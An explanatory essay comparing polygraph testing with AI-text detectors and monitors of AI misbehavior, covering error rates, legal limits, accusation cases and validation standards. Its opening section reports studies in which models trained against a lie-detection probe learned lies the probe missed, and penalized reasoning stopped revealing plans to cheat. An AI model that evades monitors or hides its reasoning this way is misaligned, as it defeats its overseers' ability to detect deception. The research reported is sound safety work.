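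Reviewers also can't always tell from a log whether an agent was lying or mistaken. When a probe flags a statement as deceptive, there may be no further evidence, and the alarm is then about as hard to check as a polygraph chart. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

### What happens when developers train against a monitor

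Developers can use a monitor's alarms to train a model by penalizing whatever triggers them. The danger is that the model learns to avoid the alarms instead of the misbehavior. A polygraph examinee may also learn to beat the test, but nobody tests a suspect many thousands of times and rewards him each time he passes.

Cundy and Gleave tested this by rewarding a model more for lies that the probe missed than for truthful answers, and penalizing it for lies that the probe caught. They chose these rewards to imitate human raters who prefer a pleasing falsehood unless something alerts them to it. The outcome depended heavily on the probe's sensitivity. When the probe caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were lies. When it caught 57%, 93% of the answers were lies, and nearly all of them scored below the probe's threshold.

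A different training method, in which the model doesn't learn by trying out its own answers, kept lies below 25% when the detector's sensitivity was realistic. Training with a lie detector can therefore make a model more honest, although Cundy and Gleave tested this only on fairly small models and one dataset. They recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one used in training.

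Written reasoning is vulnerable in the same way. In a 2025 study cited by Cundy and Gleave, Baker and colleagues penalized a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Penalizing a model for what a monitor detects in its reasoning may therefore make that reasoning less revealing.

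## What do people do with a detector's verdict?

A polygraph test can produce confessions whether or not it can detect lies. The National Research Council therefore separates a test's validity, which is how well its results match the truth, from its utility, which covers other effects such as deterring wrongdoing, drawing out confessions or reassuring the public.

### Useful without being accurate

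The council heard many stories of confessions during polygraph examinations but found no study that directly measured the test's utility. It reasoned that any technique will elicit confessions if people believe that it usually catches liars and that failing it would have serious consequences. Since 1971, psychologists have gotten franker answers to embarrassing questions by using a "bogus pipeline", an inert machine that people believe can detect their lies. The council knew of no evidence that suspects confess more readily to an examiner with a real polygraph than to one with a fake.

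Some supporters of the polygraph seem untroubled by this. Tom McCuin, a retired Army public affairs officer, favors testing officials to catch leakers. He passes on the view of a friend in the intelligence community that the machine is often little more than a prop, and that the threat of a test is enough to get admissions.

A test that is useful because people believe in it can lose that usefulness, however. The National Research Council thought that a polygraph program would lose much of its power to deter spies if employees learned that nobody ever failed. Evidence that the test doesn't work would also weaken that deterrent effect in the long run. The officials who run such a program have to avoid believing in it too much, even though they take the test too.

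The same distinction applies to AI-text detectors. Warning students that software will check every essay may discourage some from cheating, even if the software is inaccurate. But a university that keeps a detector only as a deterrent has no grounds to punish anyone based on its scores.

### Treating a pass as clearance

The council worried more about officials overrating the polygraph than about examinees doing so. It spoke to polygraph and counterintelligence staff at several agencies, including the FBI, and found a widespread belief that someone who passes is "cleared" of suspicion. An agency that believes this may relax its other precautions.

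The National Research Council used the example of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow for many years before his arrest in 2001. After the case, the FBI tested about 700 of its staff, and its director said that fewer than 1% had results that remained unresolved. The council thought that if Hanssen had taken tests like these three times in 15 years of spying, he would probably have passed for long enough to do considerable damage, even without using any tricks.

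One can check this on the council's model curve. If a program fails 1% of loyal employees and its accuracy index is 0.80, it catches about 13% of spies per test. Three independent tests would catch 34%. With an index of 0.90, which the council thought too optimistic, three tests would catch 66%. Tests of the same calm liar are probably not independent, so the real figures would be lower.

A pass from such a program means very little. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy and the test catches 13% of spies, an employee who passes still has about a 1 in 1,140 chance of being a spy. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow.

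Agencies can also make the opposite mistake. A commission led by the former FBI director William Webster reported that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases that left officers effectively suspended, sometimes for years. The commission advised the FBI not to punish anyone on polygraph results alone. The National Research Council agreed but complained that the commission had not addressed spies who pass the test.

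A teacher who takes a low AI score as proof that a student wrote an essay makes the same mistake as an agency that takes a passed lie detector test as proof that someone told the truth. Even Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text, missed most of the rewrites by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

### Do people follow automated verdicts?

In several experiments, people often rejected a machine's verdict, which is surprising if officials and teachers tend to overrate detectors.

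Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, collected 1,640 statements about people's plans for the coming week. Some writers described a real plan, and others pretended a stranger's plan was their own. A program trained on four fifths of the statements classified 69% of the rest correctly.

The researchers then asked 586 people to rate statements from that last fifth on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). One group saw no automated verdict. A second group's slider started at the program's score, and they could move it anywhere. A third group's slider also started at the program's score, but they could move it by only 10 points either way.

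| Who decided | Liars caught | Truthful people wrongly judged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 76% | 40% | 69% |
| People alone | 24% | 22% | 50% |
| People free to overrule the program | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| People limited to 10 points | 60% | 26% | 67% |

People who could overrule the program did about as well as chance. They mostly moved the slider toward "truthful" and ended up accusing liars about as often as truthful people. Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped that people would spot implausible details, such as a traveler's plan to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which the Underground doesn't serve. But people did not improve on the program's judgments even when its score was near the midpoint between "truthful" and "deceptive".

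The drop in accuracy from 69% to 51% depends on the base rate of lies, which was about half for these statements. If only 5% had been lies, the program would have been right 61% of the time and the people who overruled it 73%, but only because they accused fewer people. Their accusations would still have been worthless, since they could not tell liars from people telling the truth.

These participants didn't know how accurate the program was. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) told participants how accurate the AI was. Each of 373 people judged ten statements about events such as a car accident or an operation, with help from an AI that the researchers had made up. Its verdicts were right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others, and each verdict came with a level of confidence.

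When the AI rated a statement deceptive, people's ratings were on average 19 points closer to the truthful end of a 100-point scale than the AI's. When it rated a statement truthful, their ratings were only 5 points closer to the deceptive end. People trusted the accurate AI more than the inaccurate one, but not enough. They reached an accuracy index of 0.76 with its help, while the AI alone scored 0.90. People helped by the inaccurate AI scored 0.57, which was not significantly different from the 0.54 it scored alone.

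People departed furthest from the AI's most confident accusations, which gave the paper its title. Part of the gap arises because the participants' slider started at the midpoint. Someone who ignored the AI and left the slider there would be about 5 points from a hesitant verdict and 45 from a very confident one. But that should apply whether the AI judged a statement a lie or the truth, and the gap grew with confidence only for accusations. People therefore do seem reluctant to call someone a liar, even on good advice.

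### The people who ask for a verdict

A larger experiment found a group who behaved very differently. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), 2,040 people each judged one statement about somebody's weekend plans. They knew that half the statements were lies. They earned a bonus for a correct answer, and an accusation could cost the statement's writer money.

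Without a tool, judges accused only 19% of the writers of lying. A second group automatically received the verdict of a lie-detection program and accused 30%. When the program labeled a statement a lie, only 40% of these judges made the accusation. A third group could buy the verdict for £0.05, and 31% of them did. 58% of the buyers accused the writer, and among buyers whose verdict was "lie", 85% did.

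Half the statements were lies, so an accusation rate of 58% was much nearer the right one than 19%, though *Futurism*'s account of the study, *Researchers Claim Ominous New AI System Can Detect Lies* (Tangermann, 2024), describes the rise as a massive spike. The problem is that the program was not accurate enough to deserve such trust. It caught 81% of lies but also flagged 47% of true statements. If only 5% of statements had been lies, about 8% of its accusations would have been correct.

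The difference may arise because people who like to accuse others are also more likely to buy a lie detector. The researchers tested this with a fourth group, whose members could ask for the verdict but then learned it was unavailable. Those who asked accused 28% of writers, compared with 21% for those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Buyers may be slightly more suspicious than other people, but most of the jump to 58% seems to come from seeing the verdict.

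Buyers also tended to think the program was better than the average person, or better than themselves. The conflict between the experiments may therefore be smaller than it looks, because an average can make everyone look mildly skeptical when a minority is following the program closely. Von Schenk and colleagues calculate that if about a third of people follow the program and the rest ignore it, a group that receives its verdict automatically should accuse about 30% of writers, as theirs did.

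The judges' lack of information probably matters too. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) points out that they knew only that the program did better than people do, and never learned that it was right just 67% of the time.

Much like the buyers, a teacher who uploads an essay because it seemed odd has asked for a verdict. If the experiments are a guide, this teacher is more likely to act on a flag than one whose software scores every essay automatically. But the participants were judging strangers from only a short text, for small sums of money, while a teacher knows the student and may have to defend the accusation.

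### The Pentagon's search for leakers

The Pentagon's recent polygraph tests show that a result can have little to do with what happens next. Lamothe and Nakashima's *Hegseth team told to stop polygraph tests after complaint to White House* describes a first round in spring 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was looking for people who had talked to reporters. One military aide got an inconclusive result and later became a senior adviser. Another adviser, who feared being tested next, complained to the White House, which had the tests stopped. Hegseth also fired three senior appointees and accused them of leaking. They denied it, and his team presented no evidence.

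That autumn the Pentagon proposed routine, random polygraph tests and strict nondisclosure agreements at its headquarters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* (2025).

The search for leakers resumed in August 2026, after reports about the state of American weapons stockpiles. Investigators polygraphed roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, according to a New York Times story relayed by the Libertarian Institute's *Dozens of Joint Staff Members Given Polygraphs in Hunt for Leakers* (2026). CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) reports that those tested included some of the highest-ranking officials in the US military.

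In late October the Pentagon fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, a top planner on the Joint Staff. A Pentagon official said Sylvia had failed polygraph tests. Attorneys cited in CBS News' *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws* (2026) said this disclosure may have broken privacy law. A US official cited in Caputo and Novelly's *Fired general admitted to leaking classified Iran and Ukraine info, report says* (2026) said Sylvia acknowledged misconduct after failing four tests.

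*Leak investigation led to firing of Joint Staff member and DOJ referral* (Brest, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's spokesman instead credited an "extensive" Air Force investigation and said the matter had gone to the Justice Department. He declined to say more, so the public can't tell what evidence the investigators had besides the polygraph and the reported admission.

How much could failed tests prove in a search like this? Suppose that exactly one of 50 people leaked, and that the test catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 16% of truthful people, as in the council's example with a strict threshold. About eight innocent people would fail, and someone who failed once would have a 9% chance of being the leaker. Four failures in a row would raise that to 93% if the tests were independent. They probably aren't, since the same anxiety could cause every failure, and an examiner who knows about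 the first may expect another. (The true number of leakers and the tests' real error rates are unknown.)

A genuine admission is much stronger evidence than any number of failed tests, and investigators can check it against phone and computer records. But police also believed the confession in the Fusco case was genuine. Even a genuine admission would show only that the polygraph was useful in an interrogation, not that it can detect lies.

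Critics doubt that officials use polygraph tests mainly to detect leakers. George Maschke, who founded the website AntiPolygraph.org and once failed a polygraph test, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that officials have used the tests on and off since the 1990s to scare sources away from reporters. A test used this way can silence people who have leaked nothing, and its accuracy hardly matters. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) draws on 27 years at the CIA to warn that the tests can give a false sense of certainty.

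### Accused students and writers

Australian Catholic University used Turnitin's detector in a far larger number of cases. In October 2025 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university said these figures were overstated. It dismissed about a quarter of the referrals after investigating them.

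The university treated the score as grounds for suspicion and then asked students to supply the other evidence, including handwritten notes and internet search histories, to rule out AI use. One nursing student waited about six months for the university to clear her, and her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs. The university said it dismissed cases where the Turnitin report was the only evidence, and it abandoned the detector in March 2025.

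We can't infer the share of flags that were wrong from the quarter of cases that were dismissed. The university may have dismissed some correct flags because the evidence was too thin, and upheld some wrong ones because an honest student had kept no notes. A search history can show that a student opened a chatbot, but a history with no sign of one proves little, since the student could have used another device.

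Freelance writers may not get an investigation at all. In *AI Detectors Get It Wrong. Writers Are Being Fired Anyway* (2024), the technology site Gizmodo interviewed an Ohio journalist with 24 years' experience who also wrote for an online content platform. The platform told her that Originality.ai had flagged her work. She replied that she didn't use AI and, by her account, got no answer. She began running her articles through other detectors before submitting them, but the platform suspended her account a few months later for excessive use of AI.

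Such an account shows how incentives affect the use of a score, though nobody can tell from it whether the flags were right. The National Research Council observed that a strict threshold makes more sense when false positives do little harm to whoever uses the test, as when an employer turns away an applicant who is easy to replace. An editor with plenty of freelancers is in that position, and nearly all the harm from a mistake falls on the writer.

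Some American universities have stopped using Turnitin's AI detector because of the risk of false accusations. Vanderbilt University disabled it in August 2023, and Oregon State did the same a month later. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022 and calculated that, at the 1% false positive rate the company claimed, about 750 of them could have been wrongly flagged. It also objected that Turnitin gave no detailed account of how the detector worked.

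Vanderbilt's arithmetic was correct, but it applied to a 2023 product. A detector that wrongly flagged one paper in 1,000 would have produced about 75 false flags instead of 750. The calculation also leaves out the cheating that a university misses without a detector.

### The case for keeping detectors

Teachers still suspect students of using AI when a detector is switched off, and their unaided judgment may well be worse than the software's. In *Do teachers spot AI?*, Johanna Fleckenstein and colleagues (2024) mixed ChatGPT's essays with real students' essays and found that neither trainee nor experienced teachers could reliably tell them apart, and that the teachers were too confident in their answers. A teacher without a detector may therefore accuse students on a hunch, and no one will measure the false positive rate of such hunches.

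Undetected cheating also harms honest students. If a course gives its top grade to the best 20 of 100 essays, and five of those 20 are AI-written, five honest students miss the grade. They never find out, so they don't complain and the press doesn't report their cases. The harm to them still counts, though a wrongly accused student suffers far more than any one of them, which is a reason to insist on a very low false positive rate.

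Detectors could plausibly deter cheating, but there is little evidence that they do. In the UK survey, the share of students who admitted to copying AI text into their work quadrupled in two years, although many universities were using detectors. The share might have risen faster without them. Determined cheats can also disguise AI text, so a detector may mostly deter students who would have copied carelessly.

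Finally, a teacher can use a flag as a reason to talk to the student, rather than as proof. This is probably the most defensible use of an imperfect score, because a student who wrote an essay can usually explain it. But the conversation can turn into something like a polygraph interrogation. If the teacher is already sure that the student used AI and says the software is 99% accurate, a frightened student may admit to something minor, and the teacher may then count the flag as correct.

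## What rules already limit these tests?

American law restricts the polygraph much more tightly than it restricts AI-text detectors, but the limits on polygraphs mainly protect employees of private companies and defendants on trial.

### Polygraph results in court

In the early 1920s, the defense in a Washington murder case wanted William Marston, the psychologist who linked lying to raised blood pressure, to testify about his test. The judge refused. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court agreed, ruling that a scientific technique must have gained "general acceptance" in its field before an expert can testify about it. According to *The Limits of the Polygraph* in Issues in Science and Technology, this rule dominated for 70 years, and most courts used it to keep polygraph results out. (Marston went on to create Wonder Woman, whose lasso makes people tell the truth.)

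The Supreme Court replaced the rule for federal courts in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Under the Daubert test, the trial judge must decide whether the method behind an expert's testimony is reliable. The judge can consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether standards control its use. The judge can also consider whether the method is generally accepted, but that no longer decides the matter. Some federal courts then dropped their automatic bans on polygraph evidence but in practice kept excluding it, mostly because of its error rate and lack of standards.

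A U.S. military rule bans all polygraph evidence from courts-martial, even when the accused passed the test. The rule was at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). Edward Scheffer, an airman working as a drug informant, gave the Air Force a urine sample and took a polygraph test before the lab results came back. The examiner saw no deception when he denied using drugs, but the urine contained methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer said he had not taken the drug knowingly and offered the polygraph result as support, but the rule barred it.

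The Court upheld the rule because there was "simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable". It cited accuracy estimates ranging from about 87% to little better than a coin toss. Four of the nine justices added that polygraph experts could take over the jury's job of deciding who is lying. The ruling allows governments to exclude polygraph evidence but doesn't require them to, and New Mexico generally admits it.

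Scheffer also argued that the government must consider polygraphs reliable, since the Defense Department uses them routinely. The Court replied that the government mostly uses them to screen staff, which has less severe consequences than a criminal trial. As a result, most American courts refuse polygraph results about a known crime, even though that use has the best evidence behind it. Agencies can still use the test for screening, where it is probably less accurate.

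Some courts that otherwise ban polygraph evidence admit it if both sides agreed before the test to allow it. The theory is that such an agreement makes people take the test more seriously and encourages them to choose an impartial examiner. Issues in Science and Technology objects that no research supports this, and that the two sides are gambling on evidence that doesn't exist yet.

### The ban on testing employees

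Outside the courtroom, the main restriction is the U.S. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, which forbids most private employers from asking a worker or job applicant to take a lie detector test, using the results of one, or punishing anyone for refusing. The Act's regulations, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1991), also ban bluffing. An employer can't connect someone to a polygraph just to draw out a confession, or even leave the machine in the interview room.

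An employer can still request a polygraph test while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft. The employee must have had access to the missing property, and the employer must reasonably suspect that the employee was involved and explain why in writing before the test. The regulations don't allow an employer to test staff to find out whether anybody has been stealing.

Requiring reasonable suspicion raises the base rate of guilt among the people tested. Suppose one of 20 people with access to a safe robbed it, and a polygraph test catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 16% of truthful people. If the employer tested all 20, someone who failed would have a 21% chance of being the thief. If other evidence had already put an employee's chance of guilt at 50%, a failed test would raise it to 83%.

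The Act also forbids an employer to fire or discipline someone over a failed test "without additional supporting evidence", but the access and suspicion that justified the test can count as that evidence. The 83% in the example already takes that suspicion into account. One in six of the employees who failed under those conditions would be innocent, and the Act would not stop the employer from firing them.

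Its rules on procedure are more demanding. The employee sees all the questions in writing beforehand and can stop the test at any time. The test must last at least 90 minutes, and an examiner can't give more than five tests a day. Before punishing an employee, the employer must interview them again and give them the questions, the charts and the examiner's written conclusions.

Some private employers can also screen job applicants. They include companies that make or distribute controlled drugs and firms that supply guards for places such as power plants, but they can't reject an applicant solely because of the result. The largest exemption is for federal, state and local governments. The Act does not cover them at all, so it did not protect the staff whom the Pentagon tested in its search for leakers. The Pentagon is now modernizing its polygraph interviews, and critics cited in Sternstein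 (2026), *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, say the field offers people few civil-liberties protections.

The Act probably doesn't cover AI-text detectors. It defines a lie detector as a polygraph, voice stress analyzer or similar device used to judge whether a person is honest. An AI-text detector scores a document, and the regulations exclude written honesty tests even when a machine grades them. A company is unlikely to break this law by running job applications through a detector, but it probably would by using software to analyze stress in applicants' voices.

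### What the Department of Energy did

The Department of Energy began screening staff with polygraphs only in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen secrets from its nuclear weapons laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the program started with about 800 people, and Congress soon ordered the department to cover 13,000. In 2001 Congress told the department to redesign the program in light of the National Research Council's review, which was then under way.

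When the review came out against polygraph screening, the department at first kept its program. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham argued in April 2003 that the department used a failed test only to trigger further investigation, which the council had said was the most any agency should do. The two leading members of the Senate's energy committee objected. That September, Abraham's deputy recommended much less testing.

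In 2006 the department ended polygraph screening "without specific cause". It expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people over the following year, instead of more than 20,000. The permitted causes include signs of a secret relationship with a foreign power and a posting to an agency that requires the test. They also include random selection, although this involves no suspicion of the person selected. The deputy secretary had argued that random tests deter people better than predictable ones.

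Testing a tenth as many people should produce about a tenth as many false alarms. If the department flagged people at the same rate as in its early screening (85 of 2,000), it would flag roughly 100 people instead of 850. But the random tests are also screening, so most of their alarms would still be false.

Other agencies did not follow the department's example. The CIA has said that classified research supports its use of polygraph screening, but outside scientists can't check that research.

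### The European Union's high-risk list

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies that make AI systems for "high-risk" uses and on organizations that use them. The Act's list of these uses includes AI systems that police or migration authorities use "as polygraphs or similar tools". This entry seems aimed at software that scores polygraph charts or is meant to detect lies from a traveler's face or voice. A polygraph whose charts an examiner scores by hand is presumably not an AI system.

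In education, the list includes AI systems for detecting "prohibited behaviour of students during tests". This clearly covers software that monitors students through a webcam during an exam, but it is much less clear whether it covers a detector that a teacher runs on coursework.

The wording suggests that it doesn't. People don't usually call an essay written at home over two weeks a test, and the detector examines the finished work rather than anything the student does while writing it. But according to the Act's preamble, AI systems in education can determine the course of a person's studies and career. A false flag on a dissertation can do that as easily as a false alarm in an exam. A detector intended for essays in timed online exams would fit the wording better, so the answer may depend on what the maker intends the product for.

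Coursework detectors might also fall under another entry, which covers AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes. A university that fails an essay because of a detector's score is arguably using the detector this way, although the detector doesn't measure what the student has learned. But the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work and don't materially influence decisions. A company could argue that its score just helps a teacher decide which essays to look at.

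If coursework detectors count as high-risk, their makers will have to examine the training data for possible biases and state how accurate the detectors are, including for particular groups of people where appropriate. Universities will have to tell students about the detectors' use and assign trained people to oversee them. A student who receives a serious penalty based partly on a detector's score will be able to demand an explanation of the part the score played. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no maximum false positive rate, so it doesn't settle whether a rate of 1% is acceptable.

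None of these duties apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027.

### Rulings on students accused of using AI

In the meantime, courts and appeals boards have judged accusations of AI use under general rules on evidence and fair procedure. The best-documented case that depended on a detector's score is *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), decided by the New York Supreme Court in Nassau County.

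Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in his university's support program. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%. His professor gave him a zero and reported him. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which rated it as human-written. The university found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

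The judge annulled the finding in January 2026 and ordered the university to clear his record, for several reasons:

- After the finding, the professor told Newby by email that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and suggested reminding it that the essay was not written with AI. The judge thought this undermined the accusation.
- The university did not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, as its own code required.
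- It ignored the results from the two other detectors.
- The official who issued the finding also decided the appeal.

Newby's lawsuit argued that Turnitin was "not sufficiently accurate", according to Newsday, but the judge did not rule on this. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found he had not used AI, but the opinion contains no such finding. When a private university disciplines a student, New York courts ask only whether it had a rational basis and substantially followed its own rules. The professor's email was unusually lucky for Newby, and it could also be read as advice on how to repeat a denial. The ruling doesn't show whether a score of 100% would be enough to discipline a student if another university considered all the evidence and held a proper appeal.

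Dutch judges have looked more closely at the evidence. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) describes three rulings by the Council of State, the country's highest court for education cases. In one, a marketing student at the University of Groningen had submitted a thesis with false entries in its reference list. He said he had asked ChatGPT to reorganize the list, and he showed an earlier version without the errors. The university pointed to three more references that appeared in the text but not in the list, and concluded that AI had invented them. The judge searched online, found a suitable source for each, and cleared the student of fraud. The court did not clear the other two students.

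The Groningen case was decided on evidence that anyone could check, and no detector score was at issue. The same was true of a case in Dubai. *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* (Ali, 2026) reports that a court upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis, citing its fabricated references as evidence. A fabricated reference is much better evidence than a detector score because a judge can check whether the source exists. But as the Groningen case shows, it proves only that AI was used on the reference list, not that AI wrote the thesis.

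Standards of proof also differ between universities. Adelphi's code required only a "preponderance" of the relevant information, meaning that guilt is more likely than not. An appeals board at the University of Groningen applied Council of State case law under which examiners must prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt. If 10% of essays were AI-written and a detector caught 90% of them with a false positive rate of 5%, 67% of its flags would be correct. That might satisfy Adelphi's standard but not Groningen's. For 99% of its flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%.

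In two Dutch cases, examiners relied on evidence besides a detector score. In a case before the appeals board of Maastricht University (2025), a Turnitin score of 21% led examiners to interview a law student, who they say later admitted using AI tools. Their case depended more on the reported admission than on Turnitin's accuracy. In a later case, from Maastricht University (2026), examiners argued that a student could not explain her text and that she wrote much better than she spoke. Being unable to explain one's own essay is fairly strong evidence, but a gap between speech and writing is weaker because many people speak a second language less well than they write it, especially when accused of fraud.

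A student who wants a judge to review an accusation of cheating may have to be publicly named. A University of Michigan student who sued over her punishment for alleged AI use asked to remain anonymous, and the court refused, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). That decision did not address whether the accusation was accurate or the university's procedure was fair. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a student in Houston successfully appealed an F for alleged AI use without suing.

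Official guidance does little to limit the use of AI-text detectors. Australia's higher-education regulator, TEQSA, advised universities in 2025 to redesign their assessments instead of relying on detection. The advice isn't binding, so a university that ignores it can still punish students under its own code.

### Who has the least protection?

A warehouse worker suspected of theft has a legal right to see the polygraph charts before losing the job. A student flagged by Turnitin has whatever rights the university's rules grant, and a court may check whether the university followed them. A freelance writer whose client trusts a detector may be protected only by a contract. These protections differ because Congress passed the polygraph law in response to that particular machine, 35 years before AI-text detectors came into wide use. The differences don't reflect accuracy, since the best AI-text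 detectors make far fewer errors than the polygraph.

These rules barely apply to alarms about AI systems. The American law concerns the honesty of "an individual", and the European list mostly covers uses of AI that affect people directly. A developer can shut down a coding agent because of a single false alarm without wronging an employee or a student.

Some monitors do cast suspicion on people, however. Google's probes look for users who ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks, and an alarm about an agent may lead to questions for the engineer who instructed it. If a company closed a user's account because of a probe's score, the polygraph law would give that user no right to see or challenge the score.

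## What should a detector have to show before high-stakes use?

Before a university or an employer punishes anyone over a detector's flag, it should know what the flag means and how often the detector is wrong about people like the accused. It should also have evidence that the flag provides information it doesn't already have. A developer that only wants to pause an AI agent can act on less evidence.

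Psychologists and doctors have long had rules for judging tests, and many of these also apply to detectors of AI-generated text and AI misbehavior. AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) is a leading American guide to tests of people, published by the national associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement. STARD is a checklist for studies of how accurately a medical test detects a disease. More than 300 journals endorse it, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015).

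### Saying what a flag means

According to *Validity*, the opening chapter of the testing standards, nobody should call a test valid without saying for what use. Evidence of validity supports one interpretation of a score for one use. Even if a mathematics test places students in the right course, a school would need separate evidence to use it to evaluate teachers.

An AI-text detector's maker can test whether a high score means that a language model probably worded most of the text, but not whether it means the student cheated, because that depends on the rules of the course. Under the standards, the maker has to support the interpretation it recommends and warn against likely misuses. A university that draws further conclusions from the score has to support them with its own evidence. For example, if it allows students to polish their English with AI, it can't rely on a false positive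 rate that the maker measured on unpolished essays.

A defined target would also have prevented the confusion at the Department of Energy, whose examiners apparently counted admissions of minor lapses as successes in a search for spies. For a misbehavior monitor, "the agent ran a command outside its task" is a better target than "the agent meant to deceive us", because an engineer can check the log to see whether the agent ran the command.

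### Reporting errors at the threshold in use

The accuracy index sums up a detector's performance at every possible threshold, but an accused student is judged at only one. Under STARD, researchers should state the threshold and whether they chose it before or after seeing the results, because choosing it afterward makes almost any test look better.

Under STARD, a study should also report the full table of verdicts against the truth, with margins of error, and how inconclusive results were handled. Their handling can greatly change a detector's apparent accuracy, as with the polygraph association's accuracy figure and Pangram's "mixed" verdicts on old admissions essays.

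The EQUATOR Network warns that its checklists cover reporting and can't show whether a study is well designed. A study of 20 essays could follow every item. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) added or changed 18 items for medical tests that use AI, after consultation with more than 240 people. Researchers are now asked to report on bias and on whether the test cases resemble those the software will be used on. But nothing forces them to do the work each item describes. In one study's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the lines for sample size, fairness checks and auditable outputs are blank.

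### Choosing representative cases

Under the testing standards, developers should describe the people they tested and point out any conditions that differ from ordinary use. In lie detection studies, mock crimes differ from real ones mainly in their stakes. Published tests of AI-text detectors rely heavily on novels, news and abstracts, which makes them different from university use. A university should test a detector on essays by its own students, written on set questions and at the usual length. It should upload them in the file format its teachers use, because stray headers and essay questions in the file can change a verdict.

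Researchers also have to account for every case. The National Research Council asks them to use a technique on everyone, including people whose responses are hard to classify, and to explain why they dropped anyone. The rule addresses problems like one in the study of the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, where researchers removed some innocent people who had failed the test.

The testing standards require a developer who claims that coaching hardly affects scores to document that claim. The equivalent would be publishing an AI-text detector's miss rate on text that somebody has tried to disguise, or a probe's miss rate on a kind of lie absent from its training data. Otherwise, a high score may show only that the probe recognizes the scenarios it was trained on.

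### What it costs to prove a low error rate

Suppose that a detector's true false positive rate is f, and that its errors on different texts are independent. The chance that it makes no mistakes on n human texts is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

1. (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n.

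So a detector that wrongly flags none of 100 human essays could still have a false positive rate of up to 3%. The table lists how many human texts a tester needs to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below a given limit.

| Limit on the false positive rate | Texts needed if the detector makes no mistakes | Texts needed if it makes one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | about 4,700 |
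| 0.01% | 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Even a good detector may fail such a trial. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, it has only a 22% chance of making no mistakes on 3,000 texts. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the tester would need to use about 19,000 texts and allow up to about a dozen mistakes.

These numbers apply to each group separately, because one threshold can produce very different error rates in different groups. A university that wants to show an error rate below 0.1% for both native and non-native speakers, on both short and long essays, needs at least 12,000 texts, which should come from different writers. If a detector always gave the same verdict on everything a person wrote, 3,000 essays by 300 students would provide no more evidence than one essay from each student, and a perfect score would show only that the rate was below 1%.

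The cheapest source is an archive of essays written before ChatGPT, which costs little more than running the detector. But old essays won't reflect any recent shift toward writing like chatbots, so the university also needs some new essays that it has watched students write. If each new essay cost $30 in pay and staff time (an invented figure), collecting 3,000 for each group would cost $90,000 per group.

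Some groups are too small for one university to show that a detector's false positive rate is low, however much it spends. A university with 200 autistic students could test one essay from each, find no mistakes, and still be unable to rule out a false positive rate of 1.5%. Universities could pool their essays to get a larger sample. Until they do, an accusation against a member of a small group has to rest on evidence other than the detector's score.

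Measuring sensitivity takes fewer texts because a rough figure is usually good enough. If a detector catches 270 of 300 AI-written essays, the margin of error is about three percentage points.

### Outside tests and retests

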